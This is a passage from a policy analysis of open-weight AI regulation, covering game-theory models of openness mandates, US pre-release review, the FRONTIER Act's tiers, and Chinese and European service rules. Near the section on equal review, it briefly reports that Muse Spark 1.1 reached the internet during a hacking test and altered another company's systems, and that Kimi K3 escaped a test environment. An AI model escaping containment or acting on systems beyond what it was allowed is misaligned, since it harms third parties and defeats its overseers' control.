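In the example, the trap occurs only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267. The mandate raises welfare when k is between 0.192 and 0.257, and changes nothing when k is below 0.192. Small changes in the assumptions can also remove the loss. In a similar example with k at 0.26, an additional computing cost of 0.25 per unit of use, or 5 percent of revenue, turned the loss into a gain. The trap can also disappear if the specialist can apply its experience to the rival's model.

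A more serious limitation is that the game leaves out self-hosting and third-party hosts, so the specialist has to pay the developer's fee however open the model is. If a mandate required the developer to publish its weights, the specialist could run the model itself or pay another host for it, so the developer couldn't raise its fee fivefold. The trap is more plausible if the mandate covers tools and technical documentation but lets the developer keep its weights private.

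### When a subsidy for model use benefits everyone

Xu and colleagues also model a government subsidy that pays part of the specialist's fee. They set the low fee at 0.8 instead of 0.5 and the subsidy at 0.5 per unit of use. If k is 0.06, then without the subsidy, the developer charges the high fee and publishes almost nothing to keep the specialist. The subsidy increases first-period use enough to make full openness more profitable, even though the specialist then leaves.

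By the paper's formulas, the developer's profit rises from 7.9 to 9.4, the rival's from zero to 11.8 and the specialist's from 13.6 to 40.1. Users also get a better product. The subsidy costs the government 9.2, less than the specialist's gain alone. Most of that gain comes from openness, because a full-openness mandate without a subsidy would raise the specialist's profit to 31.5. Such a mandate would slightly reduce the developer's profit, and the subsidy mainly serves to make openness worthwhile for the developer.

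This happens only when k is between about 0.050 and 0.066. When k is between 0.180 and 0.187, the same subsidy does harm. The developer, which would otherwise charge 0.8 and rely on heavy use to keep the specialist, instead charges 2.5 and publishes less. The specialist pays 2.0 after the subsidy, more than twice what it paid before, and adaptation falls in both periods. Outside these two ranges, the subsidy doesn't change the developer's strategy. A government would therefore need a very precise estimate of k to predict the subsidy's effect, and Xu and colleagues don't estimate k from data. They suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of experience with one model, then measuring what it costs each team to adapt that model and a rival's.

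### A weak safety rule on one company in the chain

A rule can also affect how much safety work a developer does before release. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that chooses a model's initial level of safety and a specialist that can then raise that level. The two share revenue, which increases with the safety of the finished product. Each pays for its own safety work, and the cost grows with the square of the amount of work.

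Suppose the developer and the specialist split the revenue equally, and all costs and revenues are scaled to 1. Without a rule, the developer contributes 0.25 of safety and the specialist adds another 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

Suppose the government requires the finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4 and makes only the specialist responsible. The developer can skip safety work entirely, because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, slightly more than before. The specialist earns only 0.04, but that is better than leaving the market. The rule reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

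With this split, a requirement below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose too much revenue by cutting its work. If the requirement is between 0.375 and 0.5, safety falls to the legal minimum. A requirement of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe than it was without a rule. In the paper's example, the players bargain over the split again after the rule, and safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

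Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak requirement on the specialist will backfire in this way whenever both companies get part of the revenue and costs follow the same pattern. They also assume that the developer moves first, that customers pay for safety and that the specialist can replace any safety work the developer skips. They added performance as a second quality and solved 49,686 versions of the game. Safety again fell in cases where the requirement was just below the unregulated level and applied mainly to the specialist.

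Requirements for both companies can fix the problem. In the equal-split example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product raises each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.25 and doubles safety. Each company would have been willing to do more if it could have relied on the other, and the legal requirements provide that assurance.

The EU's treatment of open models partly resembles the game. Its rules can exempt a developer from documentation duties but not a company that builds the developer's model into hiring software. The waived duties are paperwork, however, and the game doesn't fit every open model. A developer that earns nothing when others use its weights has no revenue motive for safety work, so a rule on the specialist can't weaken that motive. The game's result applies better to a developer that collects license fees from hosts, as Moonshot does for Kimi K3.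 The damage from such a developer's model could also be worse than in the game, because a host can add a request filter but can't remove dangerous material from the model's training data.

### What developers have released

Qiu and colleagues compare their game with 15 real models and find that the better ones generally keep more of their components closed. The three fully open models scored between 840 and 893 on a public ranking, while Google's Gemini, with 92 percent of its components closed, scored 1,380. But Google's older PaLM was fully closed and scored well below Meta's Llama 3. The most open models were also often older, which could explain their low scores. In a second comparison, of test scores over time, the paper lists Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 as closed, although Google and Alibaba published the models' weights.

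OpenAI's releases fit the game better. In August 2025 it published gpt-oss, which was less capable in the dangerous fields it tested than the flagship models it kept closed. Opening a weaker model costs a company little revenue if customers still pay for the stronger one. The game would predict the same choice without any exemption, so the release isn't evidence that regulation influenced OpenAI.

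Meta has switched between open and closed releases. It published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, then launched Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own apps and API. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* links the closed releases to a reorganization that created Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August 2026, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop. According to Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC*, Meta distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark 1.2 and promised to release the larger model's weights within weeks.

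Glimmer fits the pattern because it is another small model from a company with a stronger one. The promise to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then Meta's most advanced model, doesn't fit unless Meta expected to earn little from it as a closed product. That is possible, because customers who want the best closed model could go to OpenAI or Anthropic. A game with only one developer can't represent this, since it includes a model's quality but not how far the model trails its competitors. Meta also earns most of its money from advertising in its own apps, so it has less to lose by giving models away. If the developer owns the specialist in a version of Xu and colleagues' game, the developer chooses full openness because it can't lose a customer it owns. That could explain Llama, but not why Meta then closed Muse Spark.

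Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave other reasons for the return to open weights. He argued that a few companies shouldn't control advanced AI and that American open models need to compete with Chinese ones. Meta has products to promote, so these public statements are weak evidence of its motives. He also complained about regulation, but the rules he named were American restrictions on training data, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The EU's exemption wouldn't ease that kind of burden, since it doesn't waive the duties on copyright and training data.

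Licenses provide a more direct test, because a developer that valued the exemption would write a license that qualifies. Llama's licenses don't qualify, but Meta released most of those models before the Commission explained its conditions and may have hoped they would. The conditions were public when Moonshot released Kimi K3, but it still replaced K2's license, which probably qualified, with one that might bring in income from larger hosts. However, K3 probably poses systemic risk, in which case the exemption would not have spared Moonshot any duties. A better test would be whether developers of smaller models, for which the exemption has some value, changed their licenses after the duties began in August 2025.

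Market share is a plausible motive for many releases. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models and sells hosting and customization for them through its cloud business, and IBM does much the same with its Granite models. According to Xu and colleagues, Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen by August 2026. Each company that builds on Qwen is a potential cloud customer, even if most never pay Alibaba anything. Widespread use also encourages other people to write tools for the model, which attracts more users.

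Companies that sell computing benefit from open models whoever develops them. Cloud and hardware companies were among those that signed a July 2026 letter, hosted by Microsoft, supporting open weights. Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, also publishes open-weight models. If a free model leads a hospital to buy a server, the chip seller profits from the sale. Neither game about openness includes that income, which could make openness worthwhile for a chip seller even without an exemption.

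A shortage of chips could also lead developers to open their models. In the game by Qiu and colleagues, higher running costs can lead a developer with a weak model to open it fully and leave those costs to its users. US export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced chips, so some of them may publish weights partly because they can't serve all the demand themselves.

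## United States safety testing and the exclusion of open-weight models

The US government runs a voluntary program to review some advanced AI models before release. In August 2026, officials reportedly told companies that the program would exclude open-weight models. California's advanced AI law and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, instead apply to developers based on the computing power behind their models and the size of the company, so a developer can't avoid them just by publishing its weights.

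### From the June order to the August meeting

President Trump created the program by executive order on June 2, 2026. *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes it as a way for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. The administration's work on AI safety had sped up after April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws and strictly limited its release.

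Open-weight models became the center of the dispute in July, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and investors began to doubt that the American lead in AI would last. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models and illegally acquiring Nvidia's most advanced chips. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a ban on all of them. The Times also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models.

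Much of the industry objected. On July 22, more than 200 start-ups calling themselves the Little Tech Association wrote to Kratsios and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, according to *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* in The Indian Express. The letter that Microsoft hosted, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership," followed two days later with 25 signatories, and had 235 by the time Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. Amazon and Nvidia signed, and OpenAI added its name later, despite its reported lobbying. Anthropic didn't sign. On July 27 it published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who opposed a ban but wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

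On August 4, officials met staff from leading AI companies at the White House to go over the framework for the reviews. Accounts differ on what the officials said about open models. The Straits Times reports that models from Chinese rivals would not face testing. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for models made by US companies. Three people familiar with the policy told Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that it would not apply to open-weight models at all. These accounts are consistent if the exclusion is general and each outlet stressed a different part of it. But they all depend on unnamed people, and the White House did not release the framework. Hess reports that it had no plans to.

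The difference between the accounts matters because excluding Moonshot from a voluntary American program changes little, while excluding Meta could change a lot. Moonshot was unlikely to give the US government an unreleased model anyway, but Meta has both open and closed models and could be expected to cooperate. The program may also not be entirely voluntary. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that companies take part because the government could otherwise use export controls or other measures against them. If so, developers can avoid real pressure by publishing their weights.

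Meta's plan to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 became public within days of the meeting. The timing is weak evidence that the exclusion influenced Meta, because the company must have begun training its open models well before August and had other reasons to release them.

The exclusion doesn't prevent the government from testing open-weight models after release, because it can download them like anyone else. Its AI testing center did so with Kimi K3. But a review before release matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer can't recall the weights if a later test finds a serious danger.

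The administration was also divided about what should follow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent agency modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours, and he praised American open-source AI. No public sign has emerged since August that open models have lost their exclusion, but the framework is unpublished, so the exclusion could have ended without public notice.

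### Release form, compute and spending as triggers

Dahlkamp and colleagues describe the framework as focused on the top products of US developers, and note that open models don't yet match those products' abilities. If that is why the framework excludes open models, whether a model is open is a poor proxy for its ability. In mid-2026 the two criteria selected much the same models, because the strongest models for hacking were closed. But the program would still exclude an open model that caught up, and it might include a mediocre closed model from a leading company.

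A rule based on ability would avoid this, but the government has to test a model to know what it can do. Legislators often use training compute as a rough sign of ability instead, because a developer can estimate it before training ends. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers to submit any system above a training-compute threshold to the Department of Energy for testing before putting it on the market.

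A threshold based on training compute can miss capable models. The FRONTIER Act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about ten times the rough estimate for Kimi K3. Kimi K3, which set off the July dispute, therefore falls well below the threshold, although it probably counts as a systemic-risk model under EU law. Training compute also understates the ability of a distilled model.

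Company size is a different kind of trigger because it shows who can afford to comply, though it is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, argues in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that tying the duties to large investments in AI research spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

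A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball defines a model's "distribution mode" as open weights, full open source, a hosted service or installation on a device. A law with such a definition could require different safety measures for each mode without exempting any capable model.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. They had published an earlier version in June as part of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft placed its main duties on developers that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and built the most powerful models. The July bill has three tiers and counts spending as well as revenue.

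A developer enters the lowest tier when it trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. To move up a tier, it must pass both a revenue and a spending threshold, each based on the total for the previous 36 months, including affiliated companies. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
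|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Public report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Public plan for managing catastrophic risk; yearly independent audit; registration; regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

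The bill limits catastrophic risk to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Fines for breaking most of the rules can reach $1 million per violation per day.

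The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts publishing weights as deployment, which it defines as making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." The bill lists the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first sold API access and later published the weights might therefore have to issue two reports, the second covering what people could do with their own copy. The bill thus requires more information about publishing weights, the riskier form of release.

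But the developer can publish that report at the same time as the weights, which is too late for outsiders to prevent the release if they find a serious problem in it. Requiring the developer to publish the report a month before the weights would fix this, with little drawback other than the delay.

The bill also limits an argument OpenAI made when it released gpt-oss, that other open models could already do much the same. Information doesn't count toward catastrophic risk if people can find it elsewhere, but the source must be "other than a foundation model." A developer therefore couldn't dismiss a danger just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. The developer might still argue that its model's help is "publicly available" under another part of the definition, so a court might have to settle how the two parts fit together.

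### Applying the tiers to open and closed developers

The first three developers in this table are hypothetical. The small open-weight developer is the European start-up whose 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 3 trillion tokens.

| Developer | Training compute | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed laboratory | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $40 billion | Very large |
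| Mid-sized closed developer | 2 × 10²⁶ | $400 million | $2 billion | Large |
| Mid-sized open-weight developer | 2 × 10²⁶ | $30 million | $2 billion | Frontier only |
| Small open-weight developer | 1.3 × 10²³ | Any | Any | None |
| Moonshot AI, if K3 is its largest model | About 10²⁵ | Any | Any | Probably none |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google almost certainly belong in the top tier. The small open-weight developer has no duties, and would have none if it kept the same model closed, because the model used about one eight-hundredth of the compute needed for the lowest tier. Here the bill treats open and closed models equally, unlike the EU's exemption.

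The two mid-sized developers have equally large models and spend the same amount. The closed one earns $400 million from its API, so it must publish a risk plan and have a yearly audit. The open-weight developer gives its model away and earns $30 million from support contracts, so it has to do neither. The bill doesn't list openness as a reason for lighter duties, but its revenue test can lighten them for open-weight developers, because giving a model away usually brings in less money. Franklin's argument about red tape doesn't justify the difference, since a company that can spend $2 billion can pay for an audit. Dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test would remove the difference.

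It is also unclear whether companies that modify open-weight models must count the compute used to train the originals. The bill counts the compute for a model's original training together with any later training "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." Suppose a developer publishes a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and a two-person company trains it a little further on legal documents. If the original training counts, the company's model exceeds 10²⁶ operations, so the company is a frontier developer and must publish a report. If only the company's own compute counts, it doesn't have to. Ball's draft is clearer because it treats anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the modified version.

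The bill can cover foreign developers, because it applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce," which would include one in Beijing that sells API access to Americans. K3 falls outside the bill because of its compute. A later Kimi model might be covered, but its tier would be harder to determine because the bill counts only AI spending in interstate or foreign commerce. In American law, foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese developer could argue that what it pays a Chinese cloud provider doesn't count. That might keep its counted spending below $1 billion, however much it spent in total.

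The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the compute and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

### What an emergency order could do about published weights

The bill's strongest power is the emergency order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, or the model's release or internal use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

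Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights on March 1, and outside assessors discover on March 15 that the model can help design a dangerous virus. The assessors must refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then order the developer to close its own service, take down its download page and stop work on the next version. People who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them, and the developer wouldn't owe a fine for what they did. If the risk never passed, the secretary would have to keep renewing the order every 90 days, even though it no longer had much effect.

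An order might do more about third-party hosts, but only some of them. The power applies to frontier developers, and some cloud companies both train large models and host other companies' open-weight models. The summary refers to a developer's deployment of "a frontier model" without requiring that the developer trained it, so an order could perhaps make such a company stop serving a dangerous open-weight model. A small host that trains nothing would be outside the power and could take over the customers. The summary also describes these orders as the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which could prevent another agency from acting against the small host for that reason.

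The power is therefore useful for open-weight models mainly before release. But at that stage the secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was present or impending, which is hard for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. It wants this for all frontier models, but the case is strongest for those whose developers plan to publish the weights.

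### State laws and the bill's rewrite

California's SB 53 has the same 10²⁶ threshold and a very similar definition of deployment. In the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, deployment includes making a model available for use or modification, which covers publishing its weights. According to JD Supra, every frontier developer must publish a report before deploying a model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Large developers, which in California are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a risk framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The law doesn't require a developer to submit its model to the government for testing or to pass any test. It is a milder successor to SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

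New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. A New York State Senate bill, apparently the amendment that aligned the act with California's law, defines deployment and safety incidents in almost the same words as the California law. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as closely related to these two laws. If SB 315 defines deployment the same way, publishing weights does not exempt a developer in Illinois either.

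The American definitions of a safety incident fit published weights as poorly as the EU's security and reporting duties do. In California, unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical incident if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act drops that condition, so theft alone would count. Both definitions rely on the idea of unauthorized access, which means little when weights are free to download.

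As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on November 19 of a revised version that would make the federal rules a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. The full text had not appeared by November 29. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the new version also expands incident reporting. It would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build other AI systems.

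The revised bill would allow the three states to add rules such as a waiting period before the release of weights, which the original bill would have prevented. A developer that didn't want to wait might try to exclude Californians from its downloads, but people elsewhere could pass the files on to them, so in practice the strictest large state might set the release date for the whole country.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In September he hoped for a November hearing and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On December 2 there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats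 will then control both chambers, which favors Trahan's version.

### Amodei and the industry letter

In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese ones would protect US AI companies from competition without making anyone safer, since people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposes testing every sufficiently capable model for biological, hacking and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. The tests would show whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger.

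He also accepts that the tests would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation because it too would suffer from biological weapons made with AI. But an American testing law could come into force long before any such agreement, and until then it would apply fully to Meta and only weakly to Moonshot.

The industry letter, reproduced in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open weights let companies and universities build on advanced models without training one or paying top prices, increase competition, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It concedes that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates single points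 of failure. It adds that open models let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, and that defenders can then have abilities comparable to attackers'.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but doubts that broad access generally helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The letter's argument fits hacking better, because a defender can use the same model to find and fix a software flaw, though many organizations are slow to install fixes. The balance between attackers and defenders may well differ by danger, which is a reason to test models for each danger separately and a weakness in any rule that treats all open models alike.

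The letter and Amodei's proposal also conflict less than the July dispute suggested. The letter opposes a ban, and its points about price, competition and control would apply equally to an open model that had passed a safety test. They would be arguments against testing only if tests were so slow or expensive that developers stopped publishing their models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought harmed start-ups. In July 2026, others accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its business, and Amodei was answering that accusation.

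Both camps have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights. OpenAI fits this pattern poorly because it mainly sells closed models but signed the industry letter, though it also has open models. These financial interests are a good reason to look at who would pay for the tests, but they don't settle whether testing would reduce harm.

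Requiring the same tests for open-weight and closed models could help Anthropic even if Amodei's motives are entirely about safety. If a full set of tests costs $2 million per model, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $2 billion from its model, but 10 percent for an open-weight developer that earns $20 million. Exempting less capable models protects most small companies, but not one with a very capable open model, which is the kind of rival Anthropic might fear most.

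Government-funded tests would answer this objection better than an exemption. The June draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, $300 million over three years. If the center ran the tests, the main burden on open-weight developers would be the delay. The July bill instead relies on auditors and verification organizations that developers hire, so developers bear more of the cost.

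The current exclusion also favors open-weight developers, who avoid the reviews that their closed competitors face, and the chip and cloud companies that profit from open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. If he is right, Sacks's objection to companies shaping rules in their own interest applies to the exclusion too.

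### Whether equal review could work

MacCarthy argues that the reasons for reviewing closed models also apply to open ones. During a hacking test, an outside tester's mistake let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5, almost a month after putting the model on sale. He thinks it would make no sense to test version 1.2 less thoroughly because Meta planned to publish its weights. Researchers reported that Kimi K3 had also escaped from a test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

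Opponents reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. MacCarthy cites an example from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open-weight model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. The example shows that the model no longer refused, but not whether its instructions would have worked or told an expert anything new.

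MacCarthy responds that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, through distillation or further training. This is only partly convincing, because distillation copies a closed model's abilities into another model and leaves the original's safeguards in place. Customers who train a closed model further normally do so on the developer's machines, where the developer can stop them. A better answer is that testers can examine an open-weight model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and judge whether its underlying abilities make it too dangerous to publish.

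A review has little force unless the government can act on a bad result. MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail, and he thinks it could enforce the ban. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Some copies would survive, but ordinary businesses would avoid a banned model. He compares the ban to those on guns and child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce although some people break them.

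MacCarthy's argument is strongest for very large models, which most people could run only on chips rented from a company that the government could regulate. A model that runs on a laptop needs no such company, and people can share the file privately. A ban would also be more effective against businesses than against determined attackers, which is Amodei's objection to banning Chinese models. MacCarthy's ban would cover only models that had failed a test, whatever their origin, but he too accepts that American law does little about machines and users abroad.

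He relies on cooperation with China for that, which already works with US police against online scams and networks that trade in child abuse images. He suggests making safety review a condition of access to the American market for both open and closed models, and thinks the current exclusion of open models gives up bargaining power. The condition would matter to Moonshot, which sells API access and charges hosts for licenses. A developer that released its weights for free and earned nothing in the United States would have less to lose.

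American businesses that already use these models are concerned instead with keeping access to them. On December 2, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that companies across industries benefit from them, including through lower AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). BSA's earlier *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026) argued that organizations need to be able to choose between open and proprietary models because most rely on a mixture of the two.

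This is a good argument against a blanket ban but a weaker one against testing. A company that builds its products on an open model would suffer most if the government allowed the release, discovered a danger a year later and then ordered American hosts to drop the model, because the company would have to replace it at short notice. Testing before release would prevent that disruption if it caught the danger in time, but it might also delay new models.

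## Rules and suspensions that reach only the hosted service

China's main rules for generative AI apply when someone offers a service to the public, whether or not the model is open. Other governments have acted against individual services, including DeepSeek's app, ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5. Both approaches mostly exclude models run on private machines, so people who lose a hosted service may be able to run a model themselves. Little data supports the claim, often made by commentators in 2026, that large numbers of users were doing so.

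### China's rules for services to the public

Seven Chinese government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023), which took effect on August 15 of that year. Article 2 applies them to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. It exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other organizations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Article 2 doesn't mention who holds the weights or whose machines run the model.

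A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own servers for its own staff is therefore exempt. If the bank instead buys access from an API provider, its own use is still internal, but it is less certain that the provider is exempt. The measures don't define "the public," as the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) pointed out. In its reading, selling to businesses doesn't automatically exempt a provider, particularly if the customers use the model to serve the public, for example in a customer-service chatbot. A test version with enough users may also count as public, and so may a product that wraps another company's model. This uncertainty slightly favors self-hosting, because a company that runs a model only for its own staff has no outside provider that might need approval.

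Services covered by the measures have further duties if they could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The Guangzhou city government's guide to model filing and registration describes two routes for these services. A company that offers its own model goes through a full filing. It submits a safety assessment, its rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials test accounts with and without its added content moderation, so they can see how the model behaves without it. The provincial internet regulator reviews the documents and tests the model, then the national regulator does its own review. A company that fails has to change the documents or the model and apply again.

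The second route, registration, is for public services that directly call a filed model "by API or other means." It doesn't require a safety assessment report because the authorities have already reviewed the model.

| Use of a model in China | Treatment |
|---|---|
| An organization develops or runs a model only for its own staff | Exempt |
| A company offers the public a service based on its own model | Covered, with full filing if the service could influence opinion or mobilize people |
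| A public service of that kind calls a filed model through an API | Covered, with registration instead of full filing |
| A public service of that kind runs its own copy of a filed open-weight model | Covered, but it is unclear whether registration is enough |
| A provider sells API access only to businesses | Depends partly on whether they use it to serve the public |
| A developer publishes weights but runs no service | Article 2 doesn't mention this case |

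The phrase "or other means" could cover a copy on the company's own servers. But a company that trains its copy further would have a weaker case for using the lighter route, because the authorities never reviewed the modified version.

Many organizations faced these questions in early 2025, when they rushed to install DeepSeek's models. *一文浅析用户部署或使用DeepSeek等大模型AI需要注意的法律问题*, a guide to the legal risks by Li and Xu, mentions government service portals in Guangdong and Jiangsu and a locally installed assistant at Zhejiang University. The university's assistant looks exempt under Article 2 if only its staff and students can use it, but a portal that answers citizens' questions looks like a public service even if the model runs on the government's own machines.

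Filings doubled and registrations nearly tripled in the first ten months of 2025. The authorities had filed 302 services and registered 105 applications by the end of 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and 611 and 306 by November 1, 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *73 new generative AI services have been filed* (2025). The lighter paperwork may have encouraged companies to build on approved models, but cheaper and better models would have had the same effect. Neither total includes internal use, so the figures can't show whether the exemption led companies to host models privately.

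The exemption works better as a safety rule for harms that depend on reaching the public. A chatbot that spreads false news to millions has to reach the public, so the rules cover it, but a person who wants help with a cyberattack needs no audience. It hardly matters in practice whether the exemption covers a private individual who runs a model at home, because there is no service for officials to inspect.

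### Bans on the DeepSeek app

DeepSeek's app became popular worldwide in January 2025 and stored its users' data in China. At the end of that month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the two companies behind the app to stop processing Italian users' data. In February, South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended. People who already had the app could keep using it, and downloads resumed in April. Neither measure covered copies of DeepSeek's models running on other companies' machines, because people who use those copies send no data to DeepSeek.

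Bans for government employees vary more in wording. Australia's February 2025 order covers DeepSeek "products, applications and web services" on federal systems and devices. A downloaded model could count as a product, so a department wanting to run one would need legal advice. The Czech cybersecurity agency's July 2025 warning is more precise. It covers DeepSeek's app, website and API but excludes open models that an organization runs locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers.

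A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have gone much further by prohibiting imports of AI technology from China. Critics pointed out that this could make downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

Microsoft drew the same distinction as the Czech agency. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators in May 2025 that employees weren't allowed to use the DeepSeek app because of concerns about data and propaganda. Microsoft still offered DeepSeek's R1 model on its own Azure cloud, and Smith said the company had examined and modified that copy.

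Banning only the app is sensible if the concern is data going to China, because that doesn't happen with other hosts. The ban is too narrow to prevent political bias or insecure code, which the weights can produce on any machine. To address those problems, a government would have to test the model or require hosts to correct it.

The bans came with no count of what users did next. App-store figures alone couldn't provide one, because Italian downloads would drop whether people moved to ChatGPT, used another host of the same DeepSeek model or gave up. The bans are therefore good examples of how a rule can apply to one channel and not another, but they aren't evidence of displacement.

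### ChatGPT in Italy and OpenAI's API in China

Researchers studied users' behavior after an earlier Italian order. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. It restored the service on April 28 after adding privacy notices and an age check.

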